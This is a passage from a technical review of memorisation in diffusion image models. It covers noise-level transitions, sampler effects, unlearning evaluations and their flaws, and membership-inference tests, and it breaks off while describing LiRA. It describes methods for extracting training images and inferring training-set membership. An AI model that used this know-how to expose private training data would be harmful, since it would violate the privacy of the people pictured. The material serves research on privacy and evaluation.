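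Sclocchi and colleagues present this as a disagreement with Ho and colleagues, who had written that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. The two accounts may be compatible, because a low-level feature can also be large-scale. In the classifier's sense, a low-level feature can be a patch of colour or the curve of a headlight, which can cover many pixels. Noise hides fine pixel patterns before broad ones, as explained in the first section, so when an output shares such a feature with the original but shows something else, the feature may have survived the noise.

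They explain the sudden change with an artificial dataset called the random hierarchy model. A class symbol expands into $s$ symbols, each of those expands into $s$ more, and so on down to the visible data. There are $v$ possible symbols, and each can expand in $m$ different ways. The rules therefore allow only a fraction $f$ of all possible groups, approximately

$$f = \frac{m}{v^{\,s-1}} .$$

When $f$ is small, most corrupted groups break the rules, and the neighbouring symbols help show what the damaged one should have been. When $f$ is large, a corrupted group often looks valid, and the error passes up to the next level. In a very deep tree, the boundary between these cases is at about $sf = 1$. Below that boundary, the class is recoverable up to a critical noise level, above which inferring it is no better than guessing. Symbols near the bottom of the tree have no such threshold and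 change gradually.

With 32 symbols, two branches and eight expansions per symbol, $sf$ is 0.5. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, a follow-up by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), reports that the class then survives until about 74% of the belief in each visible symbol has moved from its true value to a uniform guess.

The denoiser in these calculations is exact for the rules that generate the data and has no training set, so the progression from the original, through altered details, to a different class can happen without memorisation. A sudden change of class can happen with even simpler data. When Sclocchi and colleagues used two Gaussian clouds, samples switched clouds at about 60% of the way up the noise scale. But the classifier's activations changed at every layer along with the cloud, so this dataset did not reproduce the way details survive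 a change of class.

In the follow-up, Sclocchi and colleagues studied how the changes are arranged within a picture. They took 344 images from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from its training set, and denoised each 128 times at every noise level. They divided each picture into 49 patches and recorded which patches changed together. The blocks that changed together grew with the noise and were largest at $t$ = 600 to 700. In a separate check on 10,000 images, the class scores diverged at about $t$ = 600.

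That is about 100 timesteps later than in the first study, although the set-ups were similar. Part of the difference may be because the first study plotted the most common similarity at each timestep, while the second plotted the average.

### Repeating the pass

Adding a little noise to an image and denoising it once changes the image little, but the changes add up over repeated passes. In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) started with 20 ImageNet validation images at 256 pixels and ran 100 passes, using each output as the next input. They compared every result with the original, again using the layers of a classifier.

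At $t$ = 100, early-layer features drifted quickly, while deep-layer features, which are closer to the subject of the picture, stayed similar for much longer. At $t$ = 400, all the features faded faster and the gap between the layers narrowed. At $t$ = 800, the deep features disappeared slightly sooner than the early ones. This reversal also appears after only one pass, which fits the crossing that Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart found.

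Kang and colleagues prove that a long enough chain produces outputs distributed like the data, wherever it started, if the model is exact and the chain can get from any possible image to any other. The second condition can fail. In the random hierarchy model, they changed one visible symbol at a time and found that, when the rules are strict, the valid data split into disconnected groups. The chain never leaves the group it started in, even though the denoiser is exact and has memorised nothing. Larger changes let it reach other groups.

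Natural images may behave similarly, since small steps left their high-level content in place for a long time. An image that stays recognisable through many light passes could therefore be memorised, or it could just be hard to move away from in small steps. The same ambiguity affects Sharma and Martiniani's cyclic denoising, which uses such a loop to look for memorised images.

### Comparing the transition points

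To remove chosen images from trained models, Park and Park needed values for both transitions, so they collected estimates from five earlier papers. The table lists these estimates alongside the experiments above. Values are timesteps out of 1,000 unless marked otherwise, and an asterisk marks values from the rough conversion.

| Source and basis | Output leaves the original, or collapse | Class changes, or speciation |
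|---|---|---|
| Behjoo and Chertkov, ImageNet at 64 pixels, with label | steps 150–200 of 255 (580–780*) | label fixes the class |
| Behjoo and Chertkov, CIFAR-10, no label | steps 150–250 of 512 (90–420*) | steps 250–400 of 512 (420–780*) |
| Sclocchi and colleagues, ImageNet at 256 pixels | – | about 500 |
| Sclocchi and colleagues, follow-up | – | 600–700 |
| Park and Park, citing Biroli and colleagues | 100–250 | 500–800 |
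| Park and Park, citing signal-to-noise ratios | 259 | 675 |
| Park and Park, citing work on network pruning | 250 | 750 |
| Park and Park, citing two papers on conditional sampling | – | 780 and 600–800 |

The agreement among the collected values is weaker evidence than it appears. Timesteps 259 and 675 are where the signal-to-noise ratio equals 1 and 0.01 on the linear schedule, so they would be the same for any set of images. The values from pruning and conditional sampling come from work on other problems and don't measure whether denoising recovered the original image. Park and Park treat the best choice of transition points as an open question. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they found that the prompt's influence first dipped at a median of $t$ = 761 during generation, but the timestep varied between prompts.

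Most estimates of when the class changes fall between $t$ = 500 and 800, while estimates of when the output stops matching the original range from about 90 to 780. The ImageNet model given class labels apparently still returned its input at noise levels where the model without labels had already changed the class. The label probably helps by supplying information that the noise has hidden. Judging small images by eye may add to the difference, since a 64-pixel image has little detail to get wrong.

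### What "memorization time" measures

The times also vary widely because they measure two different things. Biroli and colleagues' collapse time concerns whether the ideal denoiser heads towards a training image, while Behjoo and Chertkov's memorization time concerns only whether the output resembles the input. Behjoo and Chertkov started with images from the datasets and report no comparison with images the models had not trained on, so their measurements cannot separate what a model stored from what was still visible through the noise.

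Images that a model has never seen also survive light noising. Kang and colleagues used pictures from the validation set, yet at $t$ = 100 the pictures' high-level features lasted through many passes. Meng and colleagues proved a bound that leads to the same expectation. A late memorization time may mean that the model memorised the image, but it may also mean that the image is mostly plain sky or that a label filled in what was missing. An image counts as evidence of memorisation only if it comes back from more noise than similar images from outside the training set do.

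## How do the number of steps and the sampler change the result?

The starting timestep determines how much of the training image the input still contains. The number of steps is a separate choice. A sampler can take the same noised image at $t$ = 500 back to a clean image in 500 steps, 25 steps or one.

Common software makes it easy to confuse the effect of the starting timestep with that of the number of steps. In Hugging Face's image-to-image tool, lowering the strength from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the starting timestep but also halves the number of steps run, from 40 to 20 when the user requests 50. To run 40 steps at a strength of 0.4, the user would have to request 100.

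### From one step to many

DDIM, a widely used sampler, can jump from timestep $t$ to any lower timestep $s$. It computes the one-step estimate $\hat{x}_0$, then puts back the predicted noise in the smaller amount that belongs at $s$:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

When $s$ = 0, the noise term vanishes and the output is the one-step estimate, which is normally blurry if the jump starts from heavy noise.

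A small example shows why more steps give a definite picture. Suppose the training set holds two one-pixel images, a black one with value −1 and a white one with value 1. The ideal estimate for a noisy pixel $x$ is then $\tanh\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)$. For a noisy pixel of 0.5 at $t$ = 675 on the linear schedule, this gives 0.05, which is almost mid-grey, although neither training image is grey. If DDIM makes three more evaluations, at $t$ = 476, 259 and 98, the estimates are 0.17, 0.56 and 1.00, and the last of these is white. Each step removes some noise but keeps the slight lean towards white, which moves the next estimate further in that direction.

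If a caption ruled out the black image, the first estimate would already be 1. A memorised image with a known caption is in roughly this position and can appear sharp after one step.

A model may have memorised a picture even if its one-step estimate is blurry. In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) added extreme noise to pictures from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and had a later model, Stable Diffusion XL, denoise them. The one-step estimates were blurry, but step-by-step sampling from the same noised pictures produced images very close to the originals. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had memorised the pictures, although its developers had not disclosed the training set.

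*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao et al., 2026) measured one-step and step-by-step copying in a model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Of the images generated step by step from pure noise, 92.2% were copies. The one-step estimates started from noised versions of images outside the training set, so a copy meant the model had replaced an unseen image with a training image. Their copy rate peaked at about 26%, at noise levels equivalent to roughly $t$ = 280 to 580 on the linear schedule, and fell almost to zero at low noise.

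They then combined this model with one trained on 50,000 images, which copied nothing. Using the 50,000-image model between about $t$ = 650 and 40, and the 1,000-image model elsewhere, reduced copying from 92.2% to zero. The opposite arrangement raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swapping the models only at the noisiest or cleanest end made almost no difference.

Dodson and colleagues explain this by what training covers. Under heavy noise, even the ideal denoiser averages many images. Under light noise, the network trains on only a small region around each training image, so it can depart from the ideal on other inputs. At intermediate noise levels, the ideal denoiser already favours single images, and noised training images cover most of the inputs the network will receive. A step-by-step run can therefore settle on a training image at these levels and keep it to the end.

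The 26% and 92.2% come from different inputs as well as different numbers of steps. No study appears to have changed only the number of steps and measured copying. The closest is *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which tested between 1 and 50 steps on a small model that answers sums by drawing handwritten symbols. One or two steps gave unreadable symbols, three or four gave recognisable ones, and five or more gave clear ones. The test measured legibility, so it doesn't show how many steps a model needs to reproduce a memorised photograph.

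### Finding copies with a single step

In May 2023, Webster, in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), used one-step estimates to search for memorised images. He had noticed that the first version of Stable Diffusion could turn pure noise and the right caption into a copy in one step, whereas other captions gave a blur. His score measures how much the model changes the noise in that step:

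$$\mathrm{DCS}(c) = \left\lVert \sigma_1\epsilon - D(\sigma_1\epsilon, c)\right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $\sigma_1\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $D$ is the denoiser. A high score indicates a likely copy. Webster computed the score for the captions of the two million most duplicated images in the English-language part of LAION, using one network evaluation per caption.

Webster also devised a version for systems that return only finished images but let the user set the number of steps. It generates four one-step images from different noise and checks whether the same edges keep appearing. Carlini and colleagues had generated 500 images per caption, using sampling they had already sped up. Webster calculated that his version needed 2,000 times less computation, assuming 16 evaluations for each of those 500 images and four in total for his own. If each of the 500 images took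 50 evaluations, the number he attributes to the earlier attack, the saving would be 6,250-fold.

This saving applies to the first search. The edge test alone wrongly flagged textures and plain backgrounds, and it became much more precise when Webster also generated 500 full images for each of the best candidates. On the first version of Stable Diffusion, he had used the other score to narrow two million captions to 30,000, so that trial did not rely on finished images alone.

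Some of the copies were what he called template verbatims, in which most of the picture matches a training image but one region varies. A typical case is a shop's furniture photo that exists in many versions, each with a different carpet colour. Ordinary duplicate removal can miss such pictures because the versions differ. In other cases, the model copied a training image that belonged to a different caption. The table gives his counts.

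| Model | Exact copies | Template verbatims | Image from another caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| Realistic Vision | 90 | 32 | 15 |

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF had removed duplicates before training, which fits their low counts of exact copies. OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1 and reproduced many of the same images. The counts are a poor guide to which model copies most, because Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney with captions he had selected using Stable Diffusion 1. He ran about 100 of these captions through Midjourney by hand, changing the number of steps until a copy appeared, but did not report how copying depended on that number. All these models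 date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Researchers still use his list of 500 captions for Stable Diffusion 1. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, obtained the paired training images for 446 of them and generated 20 pictures per caption. Only 135 captions produced a picture with an SSCD score above 0.7 against the paired image. Many of the other 311 captions still produced copies, either template verbatims or copies of other images.

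Kim and colleagues also explain mathematically why a copy can appear so early. Let $x^\star$ be the training image in compressed form, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be an upper limit on the model's average squared error in predicting the noise at $t = T$, given that image's caption. If the input is the training image noised to $T$, the one-step estimate lies within a distance $r$ of $x^\star$ with probability at least

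$$1-\frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{\bar\alpha_T}\,\frac{\varepsilon_T}{r^2}.$$

On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the first fraction is a little over 200, so the noise prediction has to be very accurate for the bound to guarantee a copy. When the prediction is that accurate, pure noise works nearly as well as a noised training image, because an image noised to $T$ is almost pure noise. In the experiments, noised training images gave estimates somewhat closer to the target than pure noise did, as expected, since a little of the image remains at $T$.

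### Random samplers and inversion

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh noise at every step, so a run can drift away from the original image at any step. If many runs from one noisy input still return to that image, either the input contains enough of the image to recover it or the model supplies what is missing. DDIM in its usual form adds no fresh noise, so the same input always gives the same output. To repeat the test with DDIM, the tester has to add new noise to the original image.

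For captioned runs from pure noise, the choice of sampler may matter little. Kim and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with both samplers, at 50 steps each, and got much the same measurements of how copies form.

A deterministic sampler can also run backwards. The DDIM formula works with $s$ above $t$, so repeated steps can turn a clean image into something that looks like pure noise. Running forwards again approximately retraces the path, and with small enough steps it ends close to the original. This procedure, called inversion, does not require the model to have trained on the image, and people use it to edit their own photographs. The noise it produces encodes the image's content, so restoring an image this way is weak evidence of memorisation.

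Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, make inversion more informative by asking how ordinary the required noise is. Instead of running the sampler backwards, they search for a whole distribution of noise that makes the model reproduce the image. Each noise value $i$ has its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the score is the distribution's divergence from standard normal noise:

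$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\right).$$

A score of 0 would mean that ordinary random noise reproduces the image, and higher scores mean that the noise has to be chosen more specifically. Stable Diffusion 1 uses 16,384 noise values for a standard picture, so shifting the mean of each by just 0.1 gives a score of about 82.

The score was tested on a CIFAR-10 model that had reproduced 99 of its training images among a million random outputs. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of a comparison group of other training images, the score identified 89.9% of the 99, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary training error.

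A low score does not show that an image was in the training set. Ma and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 face photographs, then searched for noise that would make it reproduce faces from a different collection. They reproduced some of these unseen faces almost exactly, and some scored as more memorised than some of the training images. With Stable Diffusion, they could reproduce almost any image once they stopped requiring the noise to be ordinary. For that model they also searched for a suitable prompt, using blends of word vectors that no user could type, so their score describes a worst case.

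### Guidance and the initial noise

With a caption, the result also depends on guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Kim and colleagues show what this does in the first step from pure noise. The promptless estimate lies near the average of the training images, $\mu$, while the prompted estimate for a memorised caption lies near the training image, $x^\star$. At guidance scale $g$, the combined estimate is therefore close to

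$$\mu + g\,(x^\star-\mu).$$

At the guidance scale used, $g$ = 7.5, the guided prediction is the training image with every difference from the average magnified 7.5 times. The next input therefore contains traces of the training image, so the promptless prediction also starts moving towards it. If the predictions with and without the prompt are both close to the training image at the last step, so is the output.

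Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, tested when guidance has this effect by starting runs from pure noise without guidance and switching it on at different timesteps. In one example with 50 steps, switching it on at $t$ = 779 gave the memorised image, while switching it on one step later, at $t$ = 759, gave a new one. In two other examples from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the change came at about $t$ = 800 and $t$ = 650. In a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that they had trained further on 10,000 images, it came at about $t$ = 500 across prompts.

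An attraction basin is the region where guidance leads to the memorised image. A run without guidance eventually leaves the basin, and at that point the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt drops sharply. Switching guidance on then avoids the copy. Switching it on much later also avoids the copy, but the image matches the prompt poorly.

These timesteps do not give the noise level from which denoising will recover a training image. The unguided run had begun forming a different picture by $t$ = 759, but a training image noised to the same point still contains some of its own layout and colour, so denoising might well recover it even if guidance started later.

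When a run leaves the basin also depends on its initial noise. In *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that runs with the same prompt left the basin at different timesteps. When they adjusted the noise to reduce the difference between the two predictions at the first step, the runs left earlier. This let them switch guidance on at $t$ = 840 to 900 and get less copying than unadjusted noise gave at 720 to 780, for a similar match to the prompt. When they adjusted each noise sample separately and more strongly, they could use guidance from the start.

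According to *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026), Jeon and colleagues developed a similar approach at about the same time. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) describes a method of this kind that also penalises improbable noise, which keeps the search close to noise that a user might draw.

Because these methods search for favourable noise, they do not measure how often random noise avoids a copy. But the variation that Han and colleagues found before any adjustment is a reason to repeat a captioned test with several noise samples. A single failure to reproduce an image may be due to the particular noise sample used.

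## When is a faithful reconstruction evidence of memorisation?

In the noise-and-denoise test, someone adds noise to a training image and has the model restore it. To conclude from a close match that the model has stored the image, we must also assume that a model that had never trained on the image would have failed to restore it.

That premise is doubtful at $t$ = 250, the starting timestep that most of the studies below use. For a portrait of 256 by 256 pixels on the linear schedule, the image's coefficient is then 0.72 and the noise's is 0.69. After the image is rescaled to full strength, each pixel has a random error of about 122 levels on the usual 255-level scale, which makes any single pixel unreliable. Averaging over a block of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the error to about 8 levels, so the input still contains a fairly accurate thumbnail of the portrait, plus weaker traces of its edges.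 A model that has learned what faces look like can fill in much of the rest, and SSCD is not very sensitive to fine detail.

The relevant quantity is a difference between two models. Let $s$ be a similarity score, and let $\hat{x}_{\text{with}}$ and $\hat{x}_{\text{without}}$ be the images returned by a model trained with $x$ and by an otherwise identical model trained without it. Averaged over noise samples, the effect of having trained on the image is

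$$\Delta(x,t)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,\hat{x}_{\text{with}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,\hat{x}_{\text{without}})\big].$$

If the first term is 0.87 and the second is 0.86, training on the image made almost no difference. Most published uses of the test report only the first term.

### How unlearning research uses the test

The test is common in research on data unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on particular images, without retraining it. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) picked six faces at random from CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, and tried to remove each one separately from a model trained on that set. To check each removal, they noised the face to $t$ = 250, denoised it and compared the output with the original using the SSCD score.

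The original model scored 0.87. Fine-tuning it (training it further) on the remaining portraits left the score at 0.87. The method they propose, called SISS, adds a second goal to this fine-tuning. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L_{\text{keep}} - c\,L_{\text{delete}},$$

where $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the denoising error on the portraits to be kept, $L_{\text{delete}}$ is the error on the one to be deleted, and $c$ keeps the second term's pull on the weights to about a tenth of the first's. Two versions of SISS brought the score down to 0.36 and 0.32. Plain gradient ascent, which only raises the error on the deleted portrait, brought it down to 0.02 but ruined the model. Its FID rose from 30 to 334.

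Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that the signal at $t$ = 250 is strong, but argue that a model that doesn't reproduce the face even from that signal is unlikely to produce it from pure noise. This is a reasonable claim about the altered model, but it doesn't show that the original model had memorised the face. SISS trains the model to denoise one portrait badly, and the test measures how badly the model denoises it. The same training would presumably lower the score of a portrait that wasn't in the original training data.

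Two later papers reuse the test. In *ReTrack*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model to treat a noised copy of the deleted image as if it came from one of the image's ten nearest neighbours in the remaining data. They also make the doubtful inference explicit, writing that the score indicates "how much of the training image's information is retained by the model". In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) delete 50 images one after another, as a company receiving a stream of deletion requests would have to.

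The table gives the CelebA-HQ results, all from $t$ = 250. EraseDiff is an older method that trains the model to predict unrelated random values when it receives the deleted image. The first SISS entry is for the version that scored 0.36.

| Model | Alberti and colleagues, single deletions: SSCD (FID) | Shi and colleagues, single deletions: SSCD (FID) | Jeong and colleagues, after 50 deletions: SSCD (FID) |
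|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 (30) | 0.88 (18) | – |
| Fine-tuned on remaining data | 0.87 (20) | 0.89 (22) | 0.86 (20) |
| SISS | 0.36 (25) | 0.50 (22) | 0.68 (39) |
| ReTrack | – | 0.41 (21) | 0.41 (31) |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 (118) | 0.33 (113) | 0.20 (141) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 (334) | 0.14 (425) | 0.11 (441) |

### Low scores from damaged models

Gradient ascent has the lowest SSCD in every column and the worst FID. A model that can no longer generate faces will return nothing resembling the original, whether or not its weights retain any trace of it. Jeong and colleagues warn about this, and for Stable Diffusion they also report a stricter measure from the SISS paper. Under this measure, a deletion succeeds only if none of 16 images generated from the caption is a copy and their average quality exceeds a set minimum. Gradient ascent had an SSCD of 0.02 on this task but a success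 rate of zero, while their method succeeded for 98.6% of the images.

FID can also miss damage that affects only one picture. When Park and Park ran SISS on the same six faces, the unlearned model's FID was 23, a good score. They asked three language models to rate the pictures the unlearned model returned for the deleted faces, from 0 for an obvious failure to 1 for a realistic image. The average ratings were 0.22 from ChatGPT-5, 0.13 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Restricting the unlearning to timesteps 250 to 750 and to coarse image content raised the ratings to between 0.50 and 0.83. Visible damage is also a privacy problem, since an outsider could use it to work out which images someone had asked to delete.

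Park and Park also propose a normalised SSCD score, intended to stop a ruined picture from counting as a success. Instead of comparing the original $x_0$ with the output $\hat{x}$, it compares $x_0$ with a point at a fixed distance $\rho$ from it, in the direction of the output:

$$\text{SSCD}\!\left(x_0,\; x_0+\rho\,\frac{\hat{x}-x_0}{\lVert\hat{x}-x_0\rVert}\right).$$

The printed formula divides by the squared length, but the accompanying text describes a fixed distance. With $\rho$ set to 100, a portrait of this size changes by an average of about 0.23 per value. A lower score counts as better unlearning. At $t$ = 250, gradient ascent does better than SISS on the ordinary score (0.13 against 0.34) but worse on the normalised score (0.55 against 0.43).

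Normalising removes information about how close the output came to the original. For a close reconstruction, the formula can make a small error as large as any other. Fine-tuning on the remaining data has an ordinary score of 0.87 but a normalised score of 0.61, not far from gradient ascent's. The normalised score may help compare unlearning methods, but it can't show whether a model memorised an image.

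### High scores from ordinary denoising

The opposite mistake is to read a score of 0.87 as a measure of memorisation. Alberti and colleagues did not test any faces outside the model's training data, and neither Shi and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues report a score for such faces. No published study appears to report one for this test, or to apply the test to a face model retrained without the deleted portrait. So nobody knows how far below 0.87 the score should fall after a successful deletion, if at all.

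Another experiment in the SISS paper does include a retrained model. Alberti and colleagues mixed a picture of a T-shirt into MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a rate of 1%. They measured the picture's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns the picture a lower probability. It was 1.00 for the original model, 6.17 for a model retrained without the T-shirt, and 8.09 and 8.68 after the two versions of SISS. The unlearned models therefore assigned the T-shirt a lower probability than the model retrained without it. The 6.17 doesn't indicate what would happen with faces, because a model can learn a great deal about a missing portrait from 29,999 others but very little about a T-shirt from digits.

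The same experiment shows that different signs of memory can lead to different conclusions. Fine-tuning on the digits alone cut the share of T-shirts among generated images from 0.74% to 0.04%, but raised the negative log-likelihood only to 1.19. Likewise, the score for faces stayed at 0.87, but the images the model generates from pure noise may have changed.

Park and Park come closest to providing a control with unseen images. They applied two membership tests based on denoising error. In the original model, the errors on unseen images were 1.32 and 1.12 times those on training images. After SISS, the errors on deleted images were 108 and 278 times those on training images. Park and Park's own changes reduced these ratios to about 6 and 53, still far above those for unseen images. If retraining would have turned a deleted image into an ordinary unseen one, these methods raised its error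 far more than retraining would have. The small gap in the original model also suggests that an unseen face would have an SSCD score not much below 0.87, though denoising error and SSCD are different measures.

The scores are also suspiciously uniform. Shi and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen faces, which averaged 0.88 in the original model with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Models usually memorise some images far more than others, so memorisation scores should vary more. The scores would be about this uniform if they measured how well the model denoises portraits in general.

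On CIFAR-10, the original model in the same paper scored only 0.54. This probably reflects smaller images more than weaker memorisation. A block one sixteenth of the image's width contains 256 pixels in the portraits but four in a CIFAR-10 image. At $t$ = 250, averaging over that block leaves an error of about 8 levels in the portraits and 61 in CIFAR-10. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even at the same timestep.

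Jeong and colleagues found that the score of a deleted face can rise again as the model processes later requests, and they interpret this as a partial reversal of the deletion. They may be right, but part of each update trains the model to denoise the remaining portraits well, which could also restore its general skill on a face it had learned to denoise badly. Without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell whether the model has recovered its memory of the face or only its general denoising skill.

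With enough capacity and training, a model trained with ReTrack's loss would become the ideal denoiser for the remaining data, which would return a neighbour of the deleted face. However, a real network trained on the remaining portraits would probably generalise and restore the deleted face fairly well from $t$ = 250. A low score would then mean that ReTrack had moved the model away from how a retrained model behaves.

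### Starting from more noise

The more noise the input contains, the less a good match can be explained by signal left over from the original image. Park and Park repeated their tests from $t$ = 500. To check for side effects, they also tested the five nearest neighbours of each deleted face, which they had not tried to remove. In the original model, these neighbours averaged 0.88 from $t$ = 250 and 0.74 from $t$ = 500.

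A model that had stored its training portraits exactly would not show that drop. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the typical margin $m$ for a portrait this size is about 2,100 at $t$ = 500. The ideal denoiser for 30,000 images needs a margin of only about 21 to pick out the right one, so it would return an exact copy from either timestep. The fall to 0.74 suggests that the real model was rebuilding faces from the detail that remained after noising. Because 0.74 is still well above the 0.5 threshold that some studies of copying use, applying that threshold here could mistake reconstruction for memorisation.

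At very high noise, a sharp one-step estimate can itself be evidence of memorisation. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on small and much larger sets of images. Given very noisy inputs, the model trained on few images still produced sharp pictures, while the one trained on far more produced blurs. Many different pictures fit such an input, so the input can't determine the sharp detail. If the model had few training images, they are the likely source. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it doesn't provide a cut-off for sharpness.

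The same paper gives a theoretical reason to distrust tests at low noise. It models a collection as a mixture of many kinds of picture, some so rare that the training set contains only one example. At each noise level, the model's expected error on new data is then at least

$$\text{err}_{\text{unseen}} + \tau_1\,\text{err}_{\text{single}},$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{unseen}}$ is the part due to images outside the training set, $\text{err}_{\text{single}}$ is the error on those lone examples, and $\tau_1$ depends on how common such rare kinds are. At low noise $\tau_1$ can be relatively large, so fitting lone examples closely helps the model with new images of the same kind. Heavy noise blurs the kinds together and $\tau_1$ shrinks, which removes that benefit. A close fit at low noise is therefore compatible with good generalisation. Shah and colleagues used this idea to train models that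 see only noised copies of their images at high noise levels. With 300 training faces, the share of generated images very similar to a training face fell from 48% to 30%, with slightly better image quality.

Daras and colleagues also started from heavy noise when they took Stable Diffusion XL's step-by-step reconstructions as a sign of memorisation. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. With an exact denoiser, the original and the step-by-step result are like two independent draws from the set of images that fit the noisy input, and the one-step estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of that set. For a step-by-step result $\tilde{x}$, it follows that

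$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde{x}-x_0\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}_0-x_0\rVert^2 .$$

Denoising alone should therefore give a sharp picture that is, on average, further from the original than the blurry one-step estimate. If the sharp pictures are consistently closer, memorisation is a natural explanation. But Daras and colleagues show only a selection of pictures, without reporting their distances from the originals. Because the training set was undisclosed, they also couldn't compare images confirmed to be in it with images confirmed to be outside it. They say only that the images they used were "potentially" in it.

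### What a sound test needs

A sound test starts by comparing the reconstruction with reconstructions of similar images that were not in the training set. For a celebrity portrait, these would be other portraits from the same source, with the same cropping and resolution, checked to make sure they have no near-duplicates in the training set. Dodson and colleagues compared denoising error on training and unseen CIFAR-10 images at every noise level. Their model trained on 1,000 images did better on training images than on unseen ones, mainly at intermediate noise, while the model trained on 50,000 generalised well. They caution that such a gap is not a definitive measure of memorisation. A model can restore new images poorly without replacing them with training images, so it also helps to check what the wrong outputs resemble.

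A faithful reconstruction may only mean that the image is easy to reconstruct, such as a face against a plain background. Comparing it with reconstructions of images outside the training set cannot rule this out. That requires a second model trained without the image. Retraining for every image would take a lot of compute, but splitting the collection in half and training one model on each half gives every image a control, the model that was not trained on it. If the halves are large, the two models should have almost the same general skill. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) also notes this convergence. The next section covers an inpainting experiment that similarly compares results with and without the image in training, but hides part of the picture instead of adding noise.

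Both models should then denoise the image from a range of starting timesteps. At low noise they will both restore it, and at very high noise both may fail. Memorisation would appear as a range of noise levels where only the model trained on the image still restores it. A test at a single timestep can easily miss that range. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that, as the training set grew to 1,000 faces, performance on unseen faces improved first at low noise. A test confined to low noise could therefore miss memorisation that remains at higher levels.

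Each timestep also needs several noise samples, with the same samples given to both models. Jeong and colleagues used one fixed sample, which makes their comparison of methods fairer but doesn't show how much the scores depend on that sample. An average can hide the fact that a model reconstructs an image exactly in some runs and not at all in others, so the share of close matches is worth reporting too.

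The tester should set the similarity threshold from the non-members' scores before looking at the image in question. If training had no effect, that image would have about a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 comparable non-members. Six faces are too few to support a claim that strong. Claims based on an image's stability under repeated noising and denoising need the same controls.

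## Can denoising reveal that an image was in the training set?

Comparing how well a model denoises an image and similar ones from outside the training set can test a claim of memorisation. It can also show whether the image was in the training set, which is called membership inference. This can work even if the model doesn't reproduce the image, as long as training on the image made the model slightly better at denoising it.

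The usual test noises the image to a timestep $t$, has the model predict the noise, and measures the squared error, written $\ell$. Training reduces this same error, so it should tend to be lower for members. It also measures how close a one-step reconstruction comes to the original, because

$$\hat{x}_0 - x_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big).$$

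The simplest method, the loss-threshold attack, classifies an image as a member if its error is below a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold raises both rates. Researchers usually hold the false positive rate at 1% or 0.1% and compare true positive rates. Random guessing gives equal rates, so an attack with 1% true positives at 1% false positives is no better than guessing.

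Even a strong attack can flag more non-members than members when members are rare. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 1%, and one candidate image in 100 is a member. On average, it will flag 0.71 members and 0.99 non-members per 100 candidates.

### Setting a standard for each image

A single threshold does not account for some pictures being easier to denoise than others. Suppose a plain sky has an error of 0.020 in models that did not train on it and 0.018 in models that did, while a crowded street has errors of 0.100 and 0.080. A threshold of 0.050 would flag the sky as a training image whether or not the model had trained on it, and would never flag the street.

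The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, sets a separate standard for each image. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the model under attack, on random subsets of similar data. Some of them train on the image in question and some do not. The attacker measures the image's error in every shadow model, fits one normal distribution to each group, and asks which better explains the error $\ell^*$ in the model under attack:

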